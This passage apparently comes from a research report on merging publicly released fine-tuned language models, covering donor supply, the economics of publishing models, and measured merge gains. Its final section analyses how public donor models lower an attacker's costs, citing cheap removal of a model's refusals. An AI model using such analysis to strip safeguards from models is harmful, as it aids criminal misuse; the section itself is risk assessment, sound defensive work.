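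Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, got much better results from merging three public models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. One specialised in coding, one in using software tools and one in handling long documents. The best of these models averaged 57.8 over twelve tests covering all three skills. Merging them with plain task arithmetic gave 58.3, and combining DARE with task arithmetic gave 63.3.

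Yuan and colleagues' own method is meant to avoid the dilution that averaging causes. It averages only the changes that donors share and keeps the others at full strength or slightly above, which brought the score to 66.6. They compared boost sizes on the same tests, so some of the last two points gained may come from how they chose the size.

Wu and colleagues suggest that these agents merged well because their training had changed many weights, much as training on examples does. That explanation fits two of the three agents, but the coding agent had changed only 3.2% of its weights, a smaller share than any donor in *Sparsity Curse*, and its skill survived the merge. Interference between donors with the same skill is not the whole problem either. When Wu and colleagues used existing methods to merge a mathematics donor with a coding donor, the merged models lost more than half of the coding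 donor's score on a standard programming test.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the models were scored. That coding donor scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, which looks more like a problem with answer format than a lack of ability. If merging changes how a donor's answers are formatted, a strict grading program will record a loss of skill.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) directly compares merging with joint training. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B adapter on easy tasks in a simulated set of phone apps and another on harder ones, then compared merges of the two with a model trained on both sets of tasks. The merged and jointly trained models all completed 12% to 16% of the 168 test tasks, with no reliable difference between them, while the base model completed 6.6%. But both adapters were trained with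 the same recipe and for only about ten rounds, far less than a typical published reasoning model.

A model that has had heavy reinforcement learning can still be used as a donor, as R1's part in the Chimera shows. But the training makes the outcome hard to predict, so anyone merging such donors should test the merged model against the base as well as the donors.

### From a family's derivatives to usable donors

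The number of derivatives in a model family is a poor guide to how many donors one person can use. The table below uses a family with 100,000 derivatives, a round number chosen for illustration, and the percentages are also assumptions. The middle column is a plausible case, and the others show how much the result changes with different percentages.

| Step | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
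| All derivatives | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Not quantizations (30%, 50%, 70%) | 30,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Built on one exact checkpoint (2%, 5%, 10%) | 600 | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Has the skill wanted (1%, 2%, 5%) | 6 | 50 | 350 |
| Good enough (10%, 20%, 40%) | 0.6 | 10 | 140 |
| Licence allows the use (50%, 80%, 90%) | 0.3 | 8 | 126 |

The checkpoint step removes so many models because one family name covers several sizes and versions, and often a plain and a chat model of each. Wu and colleagues' mathematics donors and Yuan and colleagues' agents are all "Qwen2.5 7B" models, yet they start from different checkpoints. Cao and colleagues point out that the type of starting model can differ even within one series: DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the plain Llama 3.1 8B, but the 70B version on the Llama 3.3 chat model.

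Actual searches have found between a handful and a few hundred candidates. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 matches for T5-base before any filtering for skill or quality. Wu and colleagues used six fine-tunes of one checkpoint and five of another, and write that it is hard to find matched sets of donors trained on examples and donors trained with reinforcement learning. Popular skills such as mathematics and coding will have far more donors than the middle column shows, and obscure ones may have none.

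Eight donors for each of two skills still give 64 possible pairs, more than most people would want to test. Where donors are scarce, moving task vectors between base models could help. Pooling the donors of two neighbouring versions, if each had eight, would give sixteen. If people could move a task vector between any two bases in the family without loss, the checkpoint step would disappear and the eight would become 160. So far, only pooling neighbouring versions is practical for language models, and only when the versions are as close as Llama 3.0 and 3.1.

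## Who trains the donor models, and why do they publish them?

Nobody plans the supply of donor models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) counted 505,277 active language models on the Hub at the end of 2025, from 90,351 contributors, an average of between five and six each. Of the 50 contributors who answered its survey, 64% publish one to five models a year. For their role, 60% chose "model integrator" and 54% chose "researcher", with some choosing both. Only about 7% of those contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

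### What producers gain

Large companies that publish models usually have something else to sell. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) compares free older or smaller models to "freemium" software, which draws users to a company's paid services. It also notes that Meta, unlike OpenAI, may treat advanced AI more as a tool for its other businesses than as a product. NVIDIA sells the chips that most open models are optimised for, so it gains when more people run them. Hugging Face (2026), in a review of activity on its site, calls NVIDIA the strongest contributor among the big technology companies. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that for-profit organisations are 14% to 18% less likely than others to release a model openly, but Big Tech companies are 20% more likely to do so than other for-profits.

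Smaller companies often publish to get noticed. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people from 14 open language model projects. An interviewee from SCB 10X, a Thai company that builds Thai-language models, said that if a firm keeps its model private, "no one will know how good your model is". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, uses its releases to recruit people who might otherwise go to industry. Academics publish so that others will use and cite their work.

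Public bodies said they publish models because the government funds their work. The National Library of Norway releases whatever it legally can for this reason, and Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS said much the same about Teuken-7B, which took 800,000 GPU-hours of publicly funded computing to train. Public supercomputing centres also lend their machines to such projects, partly because a large training run is a good test of new hardware.

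Hobbyists mostly want models they can control. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members valued privacy and the freedom to experiment, and some wanted models for horror stories or erotic role-play that commercial services refuse to write. Some sold custom fine-tunes to businesses. Publishing a model can also bring in help. The creator of WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, so other members donated the computing power and trained versions with up to 30 billion weights.

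Many producers needed the model themselves. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team at two universities, a community group and two companies. The team wanted a model that reasons in Cantonese, and no open model did so reliably. They now use theirs to write training data for the next version.

### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on the Hub between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The table gives the share of downloads for each type of developer.

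| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

The shift towards individuals began with the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, when thousands of people started publishing adapters for particular art styles. Even when Longpre and colleagues credited each derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, the share of downloads for developers outside the top twenty still rose from about 20% to more than half.

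But these figures overstate how much training individuals do. Some of the most downloaded accounts mainly repackage other people's models. Three of them (LM Studio Community, Comfy and MLX Community) received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, largely for quantizations and format conversions. Many other popular models from unaffiliated users are tools for making images, which are no use to someone merging language models.

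Downloads are also a poor measure of a model's value as a donor. About 0.15% of the models on the Hub (2,875 of them) account for half of all downloads, but a rarely downloaded model may still have the skill needed for a merge and be fine-tuned from the right checkpoint.

### What a donor costs to train

Almost anyone with a credit card can afford to train a basic adapter. *Alif* (2025) describes adapting Llama 3.1 8B to Urdu with LoRA for about $64, using one rented A100 for 39 hours at $1.64 an hour. Researchers also train far smaller adapters in bulk. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) used more than 40,000 of them.

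Reinforcement learning usually takes more computing because the model must generate many answers for each training step. It took 441 GPU-hours for the eight-billion-weight CantoneseLLM, while the other two stages of GPU training took 61 in total. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run on models of about that size. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several published reasoning models, including DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model.

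The cheapest run in the table below comes from *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026). *PocketRL* cuts the memory needed to train a model with seven billion weights from 113 to 18 gigabytes, mainly by storing a compressed record of the gradients and keeping one copy of the weights instead of the three that other programs keep. Training then fits on a single gaming graphics card.

| Training run | Computing time | Cost |
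|---|---|---|
| PocketRL-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics | Under 8 hours on one RTX 5090 | $4.71 |
| Alif, Urdu adapter for an 8B model | 39 A100-hours | $64 |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B for agent tasks | 288 H200-hours | $600 to $800 (estimate) |
| CantoneseLLM v2 8B, reinforcement learning stage | 441 GPU-hours | $900 to $1,200 (estimate) |
| CantoneseLLM v2 30B, reinforcement learning stage | 1,256 GPU-hours | $2,500 to $3,500 (estimate) |
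| DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100-hours | About $4,500 |

The estimates assume that renting an H100 costs between $2 an hour, the rate at the end of 2025, and $2.80 an hour, the rate Chung and Du's figures imply for November 2026.

PocketRL-7B averaged 43.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 42.1% for six earlier models that other groups had trained from the same checkpoint. The cheapest of those six cost $54 to train. At these prices, someone who already has suitable training problems may find it easier to train a donor model than to look for one.

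The price of the final training run is only part of the cost of a fine-tuned model. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning a classifier of unsafe prompts, reports a total of 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, at a cost of $88.60. The main experiment's training runs took only 45 of those hours, and the rest went on pilots, data preparation and follow-up experiments. Data can be a separate expense, particularly if a developer pays to generate it with a closed model. None of the figures includes wages, and in a rich country one engineer's monthly pay would exceed every amount in the table.

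### Why the supply may be too small

Because published weights are non-rival, reuse spreads the cost of training over more people. If training costs F, each use costs d in downloading and storage, and there are n uses, then

average cost per use = F/n + d

If a donor model cost $1,000 to train, its average cost per use is $100 plus d after ten uses and $1 plus d after a thousand, where d is the usually small cost of each additional use. Because one more use never costs more than d, it is wasteful to turn away anyone who values the donor at more than d.

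The difficulty is that a producer who gives the model away has to cover F some other way. Suppose the $1,000 donor is worth $300 to its producer and $50 each to a hundred other people. The total benefit is $5,300, so the donor is well worth training. But a producer who looks only at the $300 won't train it. In general, a producer trains the donor only if

b + sE ≥ F

where b is the producer's own benefit, E is the benefit to everyone else, and s is the share of E that comes back to the producer as customers, reputation or help. In the example, s has to be at least 14%. Charging $20 a copy would bring in enough money, but it would shut out anyone who values the model at less than $20, and buyers could pass on copies.

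Standard theory therefore predicts too few donor models. Nobody knows how large the shortage is, because nobody can count the models that developers decided against training. The prediction is consistent with the Hub's two million models, which show only that b alone often exceeds F. This is unsurprising when F can be less than a hundred dollars.

The theory probably matters more for the work that turns a published model into a usable donor. Horoi and colleagues suggest publishing an earlier checkpoint as well as the best-scoring one, which helps other people but does almost nothing for the producer. The same is true of recording exactly which checkpoint training started from. Ajibode and colleagues found that producers leave their documentation incomplete because of technical complexity and lack of time.

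### Bargaining between base developers and specialists

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, work out when a base model's developer and the people who adapt it will both invest. In the simplest version a generalist, G, and a specialist, D, first agree that G will get a share δ of the revenue. G then builds a model with performance α₀, and D fine-tunes it to reach α₁. Revenue equals α₁. If costs rise with the square of each player's improvement, the profits are

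U_G = δα₁ − c₀α₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive improvement is for each of them. Each player keeps improving the model until the cost of a little more work equals that player's share of the extra revenue, which gives

α₀ = δ/(2c₀)

α₁ = α₀ + (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

G can earn more by sharing revenue with D. Suppose improving the model costs G twice as much as it costs D (c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1). If G takes all the revenue, D does nothing and G's profit is 0.125. If G takes two thirds, D has a reason to fine-tune the model, and G's profit rises to 0.167. Laufer and colleagues point out that Apple's App Store works the same way, since outside developers keep part of the revenue and their apps make the iPhone more valuable.

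In the game with many specialists, each of whom can adapt the model to a different field, contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out. A specialist whose costs are covered from the start will contribute if a little fine-tuning brings in more than it costs, and will free-ride otherwise.

The game explains fairly well why a company would want others to fine-tune its model, but it explains free publication less well. A generalist with no share of the revenue (δ = 0) builds nothing (α₀ = 0). Companies that release weights without asking for a share must therefore be earning money in ways the game leaves out, such as selling chips or cloud services. The game fits hobbyists and public libraries even less well, because its specialists seek profit.

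This analysis doesn't cover merging, because it assumes that specialists build only on the generalist's model and never on each other's. It also assumes that each specialist earns revenue in a separate field, so one specialist's work can't take customers from another. Someone who merges two donor models uses both specialists' work and pays neither. To account for this, each specialist's profit would need an extra term for the customers lost to merges and the attention gained from them. Theory alone can't determine whether that term is positive or negative.

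*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines competition between developers of base models. In its two-period analysis, openness makes an incumbent's model cheaper to adapt but can also help a rival that arrives later. The incumbent may therefore restrict openness to keep its customer from switching. If so, fewer new base models could be available to fine-tune, even if fine-tuning them remained worthwhile.

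### Does merging put producers off?

Some producers resent merging, as the complaints on the Open LLM Leaderboard showed. Those who publish for recognition or customers may stop if merges take these away.

There is some evidence that credit gets lost. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the Hub and found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. This finding is about derivatives in general, not merges specifically, and fine-tuners may be as careless as people who merge. Producers may also be asking for credit more often. In Longpre and colleagues' data, models whose licences require attribution made up 0.2% of downloads up to 2022 and 3.0% in 2025, but the share for models with no documented licence also rose over that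 period, from 17% to 31%.

The evidence that merges take users away from donor models is weaker. Among the most downloaded models, merges accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025. Even if all those downloads would otherwise have gone to donors, most producers would hardly have noticed. On a leaderboard, however, a single merge can take first place from a donor.

Most donor models seem to be by-products of other work, which is the best reply to the objection. A doctoral student trains a model for a paper and a company trains one for its own customers, and neither would cancel the project just because a stranger might merge the result. The interviews and the CantoneseLLM team's account support this, but they come from people who published their models, so they can't be used to estimate how many others were deterred.

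Even so, the reply covers the decision to train better than the decision to publish. Uploading an existing model takes very little effort, so a small benefit is enough to make it worthwhile, and a small annoyance could likewise be enough to keep the model private.

Merging can also help producers. Cheng and colleagues taught their Cantonese model to follow instructions by adding the changes Alibaba had made to its own chat model. They say that small teams struggle to use the usual training methods competitively. They published both the merge and the final model, so here merging led to more donors. *AutoLoRA* (2025) argues that software that automatically finds and combines image adapters would make adapter creators' work more visible and encourage them to make better adapters, but it does not measure whether they respond that way.

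Hugging Face reports that the number of public models nearly doubled in 2025, when merging was already easy and well known. That rules out a collapse in publishing, though the number might have grown faster without merging. A proper test would compare developers whose models were used in popular merges with similar developers whose models were not, and measure how much each group published afterwards. The Hub's public records of uploads and parent models would supply much of the data, but nobody seems to have run this test.

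## How much capability does merging public models add?

Suppose one donor model is good at mathematics and another at Japanese. A merge of the two could succeed in three ways. It could match the first donor at mathematics and the second at Japanese. It could combine the two skills to solve mathematics problems written in Japanese that neither donor can solve. Or it could score higher than either donor on average across a broad set of tests. Researchers describe all three as improvements, but a merge can achieve one without the others.

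### Keeping each donor's skill

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, trained 40 donors, one for each of five skills (instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety) on each of eight Llama and Gemma bases. They merged the five donors of each base and scored the result by

R = (1/n) Σ Mᵢ/Dᵢ

where Mᵢ is the merge's score on skill i and Dᵢ is the score of the donor trained for that skill. On plain bases with two or three billion weights, the best merging methods reached about 80%. On those with eight or nine billion, they reached over 90%.

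These donors came from one team using standard recipes. He et al. avoided donors from the Hub because their quality varies, good ones are scarce for skills such as multilingual understanding, and some don't merge even when they share an ancestor. The percentages in He et al. are therefore an optimistic estimate of what public donors would give.

R also credits the merge with whatever the base could already do. If B is the base's score, the share of the donors' improvement that survives merging is

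(M − B) / (D − B)

The two measures can differ a lot. In *Saliency-Aware Model Merging* (Park, Lee and Sohn, 2026), an image model averaged 48.0% on eight recognition tasks before fine-tuning, and eight specialised donors averaged 90.8%, each on its own task. A task arithmetic merge of all eight averaged 69.1%, which is 76% of the donors' score but only 49% of their improvement over the original model. Park and colleagues' own method scored 85.9%, or 89% of the improvement, and training a single model on all eight tasks gave 88.9%. He and colleagues also found that joint training usually does better on the trained skills, although their merges forgot less of the base model's general knowledge.

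Merging on a larger base model doesn't always preserve more of the donors' performance. In *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, Wang, Zou and Li (2026) merged MergeBench's models for coding, mathematics and multilingual tasks. Plain task arithmetic kept 94.2% of the donors' scores on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest base, and 93.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 82.5% on the chat version of that Llama model. Their own method, which merges the changes that donors share and adds back the rest separately, kept 97.3% at best.

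A merged model can also score well on average but do much worse at one skill. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged every combination of five specialised donor models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Best donor on that test | Merge of all five |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.5% | 25.1% |
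| Coding (HumanEval+) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 81.6% | 42.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| Average of ten tests | 42.2% | 46.8% |

The merge has a higher average than any donor, mostly because each donor has weak subjects that lower its average. On four of these five tests, the merge scores well below the best donor, and at following instructions it does no better than the average donor. It nearly matches the best donor in general knowledge, and on a second coding test, MBPP+, it scores 56.9%, slightly above the best donor's 55.8%.

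### Tasks that need two skills at once

A merged model can far outperform both donors on tasks that need skills from each. Suppose a model answers a Japanese mathematics question correctly only if it understands the question and then solves it, and that the two steps succeed independently. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Understands | Solves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese donor | 95% | 30% | 29% |
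| Mathematics donor | 40% | 85% | 34% |
| Merge keeping nine tenths of each skill | 86% | 77% | 65% |

The merged model scores nearly twice as high as the better donor, even though it loses a tenth of each skill. These losses compound, so it scores below the 81% that a model with both skills intact would reach.

Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model is the best-known merge of this kind, and the cheaper ones that Mencattini and colleagues found also beat their donors. Cheng and colleagues' Cantonese model combined language training with Alibaba's instruction-following training. In each case, the developers chose donors to supply particular missing skills. Merging is most attractive where data for the combined task is scarce, because a developer with plenty of Japanese mathematics problems could train on them directly.

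Merging adds much less when every donor already has the skills being combined. In *Souper-Model* (2025), Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues at Meta merged four public models that other groups had trained for mathematics in several languages. The best merge scored 51.7% on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 50.9% for the best donor and 47.0% for an equal blend of all four.

### Merging donors at random

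Hitit and colleagues have come closest to testing what happens when someone merges models from the Hub indiscriminately. They took four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) and twelve published fine-tunes of each. The fine-tunes included a theorem prover, a medical model and a model that evaluates business offers from the television programme Shark Tank. For each base, they merged fifteen random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, as well as all twelve together. They averaged each merged model's accuracy over sixteen standard tests, largely multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and common sense.

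They compared six methods, including task arithmetic and TIES. A third, Model Stock, moves the base model towards the donors' average, and moves it further the more similar the donors' changes are. The other three split the changes to each weight matrix into separate directions. TSV-Merge keeps each donor's strongest directions and removes the overlap between them, while Iso-C gives every direction in the combined change equal strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak directions after merging with task arithmetic or TIES.

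The table shows the average change from the base, in percentage points, across all four bases.

| Method | Two donors | Six donors | Twelve donors | Six-donor merges that beat the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 | 100% |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 | 63% |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | 87% |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 | 97% |
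| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 | 82% |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 | 8% |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 | 12% |

Individually, the donors averaged 1.1 points below their base, and only a quarter of them beat it. But merging six or more with task arithmetic always produced a model that beat the base. The gain from merging all twelve ranged from 0.74 points on Qwen3 8B to 1.56 on Llama 3.1 8B. TIES merges beat the base almost as often, but by too little to matter. The perfect record at larger sizes is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because any two sets of ten drawn from the twelve donors share at least eight.

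Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single donor on three of the four bases when it combined at least four donors. This claim is doubtful because, in their table, nine of the twelve Qwen3 4B donors score higher than the donor labelled as the best, which is the one they compare the merges with. Either the label or the percentages must be wrong. The result on Llama 3.1 8B is clearer, since no merge of four or more donors matched the reference donor's 59.0%.

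The version of task arithmetic in this study was really plain averaging, because the software divided the summed changes by the number of donors. The donors' task vectors were close to orthogonal. If n orthogonal vectors each have length v, then

length of their average = v/√n

so averaging twelve donors moves the base only 29% as far as one typical donor does. Such a small move can do little harm, but it can't do much good either. When Hitit and colleagues left out the division, accuracy fell quickly as they turned up λ. TIES also did worse at higher strengths, so they ran it at λ = 0.1 and kept only the largest tenth of each donor's changes.

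The study measures the effect of merging donors without judging their quality, so every donor got the same weight and bad ones stayed in. Its tests missed much of what the donors were trained to do, since they didn't cover proving theorems, searching the web or using tools. The largest base models had eight billion parameters, and bigger ones may merge better. The collection of donors also wasn't entirely random, because five of the twelve Llama 3.2 3B donors came from MergeBench.

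### How gains change as donors are added

Wang, Gu and colleagues made 10,866 merges to measure how much each extra donor helps. They trained nine donors on each of seven Qwen2.5 bases, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Five of the donors specialised in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in coding. The average loss of a merge of k donors followed

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is a floor that no number of donors can get below, A sets how much there is to gain, and b is a small correction. Five donors gave about 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave 90%. The choice of method mattered less as donors were added. With eight donors on the 32-billion-weight base, averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE were within about 2% of one another.

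The shape of this curve follows from averaging. Let the donors' task vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary around that mean. The average of k randomly drawn task vectors still has mean μ, but its covariance is Σ/k. To second order, the expected loss of the merge is

L(W₀) + gᵀμ + ½ μᵀHμ + Tr(HΣ)/(2k)

where g is the gradient of the loss at the base, H is its curvature there, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on k. It is the damage done by the donors' individual quirks, and it shrinks as they average out. With unlimited donors, the merge would end up at the base plus the average task vector. Adding donors to an equal blend therefore makes it more typical of the donor pool, and doesn't pile up their separate skills.

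Hitit and colleagues' accuracy figures fit the same pattern. Their averages for one donor (−1.11) and two donors (−0.02) are enough to fix the curve

gain = 1.07 − 2.18/n

which predicts +0.53 points for four donors and +0.89 for twelve. The measured gains were +0.50 and +1.02. If the curve holds further out, a hundred random donors would do hardly any better than a dozen.

Some of the improvement that Wang, Gu and colleagues measured arose because they tested merges on the same nine fields in which they had trained the donors, so each added donor covered another tested field. A lower loss also doesn't always mean better answers. Their merges on Llama 3.2 3B averaged 37.5% on benchmarks with one donor and 38.6% with two, then stayed just under 39% with more.

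The gains from adding donors may also shrink more slowly when the donors are more varied. In a test with sixteen fields, a third of the improvement between two and sixteen donors came after the eighth, whereas the formula with b = 0 predicts only a seventh.

### Choosing the donors

Maiti and colleagues show how much the choice of donor models can matter, using public donors that other groups had trained to call software tools. Their method finds the categories within a benchmark, which include single requests and long conversations, whose scores are only weakly correlated with each other. It picks the best donor for each of these categories, then tries merging them in different proportions. The table gives scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

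| | 8-billion-weight models | 70-billion-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Best donor | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Equal merge of all donors | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Equal merge of the chosen donors | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| Chosen donors in the best proportions | 76.5% | 80.7% |

Merging all the donor models gave a worse result than using the best donor alone. At the larger size, the three donors chosen for merging included the weakest of the four, which scored 54.5% overall but had a strength the others lacked.

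Three donors can be mixed in 36 ways if the proportions go up in tenths. Maiti and colleagues chose among these mixtures using the same questions that produced the final score, a risk they acknowledge, because the benchmark has no separate set for tuning. Some of the last two or three points may therefore be luck. MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, is a fairer check because it was not used to choose the mixture. The smaller merge scored 38.9% on it, compared with 34.2% for the best of its three donors. But the merge was worse than the best donor at following instructions and handling long documents.

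The merging method also mattered. TIES and DARE merges of the same three donors scored about 44% on the tool-use test and failed every task that involved multi-turn conversation. Wang, Gu and colleagues' finding that methods converge evidently doesn't hold for every set of donors.

Merging seems to work better when the donors come from related fields. On Wang, Gu and colleagues' 32-billion-weight base model, adding a biology donor lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076, while adding an algebra donor raised the loss on physics by 0.026. But donors from distant fields don't always interfere much with each other. Hitit and colleagues merged three public mathematics donors with three medical ones on Qwen3 8B, and the result did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's donors alone. They compared merges only with other merges, so their results don't show how much of the original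 donors' skill remained.

Merging can also add little when the donor models are too similar. Maiti and colleagues trained five 70-billion-weight models on variations of one data mixture. The best single model scored 27.4% on a test of long documents, and a tuned merge of selected models scored 28.0%.

Companies that train their own donors have more control over merging. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) credits merging with "expert-level performance across diverse capabilities within a single model". He and colleagues describe Cohere's donors as separately trained specialists. Cohere could start them all from the same checkpoint and retrain any that merged badly, but it had to pay for every one. The donors in MergeBench and most of those in Wang, Gu and colleagues' study were also trained by the teams that merged them. These results show that merging can work well, but the merges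 did not reuse other people's training for free. Maiti and colleagues' tool-use merges, TNG's Chimera and the three agents that Yuan and colleagues combined are better evidence on free reuse, because outsiders had trained and published the donors.

### Leaderboard wins

Song and Zheng mention merges that reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard when they describe how merging can outperform individual fine-tuned models. These rankings are weak evidence of added capability, partly because some donor models may have trained on the test questions. If two donors have memorised different answers, the merged model may retain both sets and outscore each donor without being more capable.

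Luck is the other problem. A model with a true accuracy of p, tested on q questions, has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/q)

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If developers submitted 100 equally good merges whose errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 3.6 points above the merges' true accuracy. Related models tend to miss the same questions, so the real effect would be smaller. But the leaderboard evaluated thousands of models, and a fraction of a point could decide first place. Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when their best merge's lead on 70 questions disappeared on new ones.

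### What to expect from a merge

Someone who averages six randomly chosen donors with a common base can expect the merge to score about three quarters of a point higher than the base on general tests. Going from six donors to twelve adds perhaps another quarter of a point. The merge will probably be worse than each donor at that donor's speciality, so a person who needs one skill is better off downloading the best donor for it.

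Merging two or three well-chosen donors adds more. On a base with around eight billion weights, the merge may keep 80% to 95% of each donor's score, and it may beat the best donor by two to four points on a skill they share. The big gains are on tasks where each donor lacks something another can supply. But even a long search for a good merge sometimes adds almost nothing, as Jiang and colleagues found with ten donors.

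## How far do public donor models lower an attacker's costs?

Someone who wants an open model to help with a crime may first have to remove its tendency to refuse or teach it a skill. They can pay to train the model themselves, or look for a published donor model that already has the change and merge it in. Let F be the cost of training, M the cost of merging, S the cost of finding and vetting donors, and p the chance that a suitable donor exists.

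An attacker who goes straight to training pays F. An attacker who searches first always pays S, then pays M if a donor turns up and F if none does. The average cost of searching first is

S + pM + (1 − p)F

which is less than F by

p(F − M) − S

This assumes that a merge would work as well as training. The table shows two invented cases, with M set at $2, roughly the price of renting a data-centre GPU for an hour.

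| | Cheap change | Expensive change |
|---|---|---|
| Training it oneself (F) | $200 | $300,000 |
| Merging (M) | $2 | $2 |
| Finding and vetting donors (S) | $100 | $1,000 |
| Chance of a suitable donor (p) | 50% | 5% |
| Average saving from searching first | −$1 | About $14,000 |
| Chance needed to break even | 51% | 0.3% |

In the first case, the search costs half as much as the training, and the attacker may as well train. In the second, searching saves money on average even though it fails nineteen times out of twenty. Most attackers who search lose $1,000, but the few who succeed save about $299,000.

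Public donors therefore save an attacker much money only on changes that are expensive to train. Removing refusals is cheap. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, cites a case in which cutting a 70-billion-weight model's refusal rate to about 1% cost less than $200. Some skills cost even less to train. One mathematics model cost $5, and using a donor that cheap can't save more than $3, even if the search for a successful merge is free and certain to succeed.

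F also covers only the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) makes the same point about cost estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI priced simulated cyberattacks at the advertised cost of using each model, which leaves out the costs of the operator's labour, obtaining computers and gaining access to a target. If these omitted costs came to $50,000, getting the cheap change for free would cut the total by 0.4%, and the average saving on the expensive change would be about 4% of the total.

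### Attackers who could never pay for training

For someone with $5,000, a saving on a $300,000 training run means nothing, because that person was never going to pay for one. If the capability is worth V to such an attacker, searching gains

p(V − M) − S

on average. Here p measures access instead of savings. In the expensive case, the public supply takes this attacker from no chance of getting the capability to a 5% chance, for about $1,000. If the capability is worth $50,000, the average gain is about $1,500. The same formula applies to an attacker who could afford F but wouldn't pay it because the capability isn't worth that much.

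These chances are correlated across attackers because a donor on the Hub is available to everyone. If a thousand people look for the same skill, either nearly all of them may find it or none will, even if the expected number of successes is fifty.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort potential users of an open model into four groups. Ordinary users change no weights, skilled developers can fine-tune on one machine, professional teams can do full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to the original developer's. They think the flow between groups matters more than any single group. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download, so p for ordinary users depends almost entirely on what stronger groups publish.

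An attacker who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Tse and colleagues write that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a merge built on it would need as much. The Combating Terrorism Center article calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since anyone with enough servers could run a stripped model and sell access to it. Customers of such a service would not need donor models or merging.

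### Why not use the donor directly?

A serious objection to the whole calculation is that an attacker who finds a donor model with the harmful skill can simply run that model. Merging it into another model takes extra work and usually weakens the skill.

The objection is right in most cases. Merging helps only if the attacker needs two properties in one model and nobody has published a model with both. Even then, merging should be compared with the cheapest alternative, which may cost far less than F.

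| What the attacker has found | Cheapest route without merging | Most that merging can save |
|---|---|---|
| One model that does everything | Run it | Nothing |
| A model with the skill that refuses to use it | Remove the refusals | About $200 |
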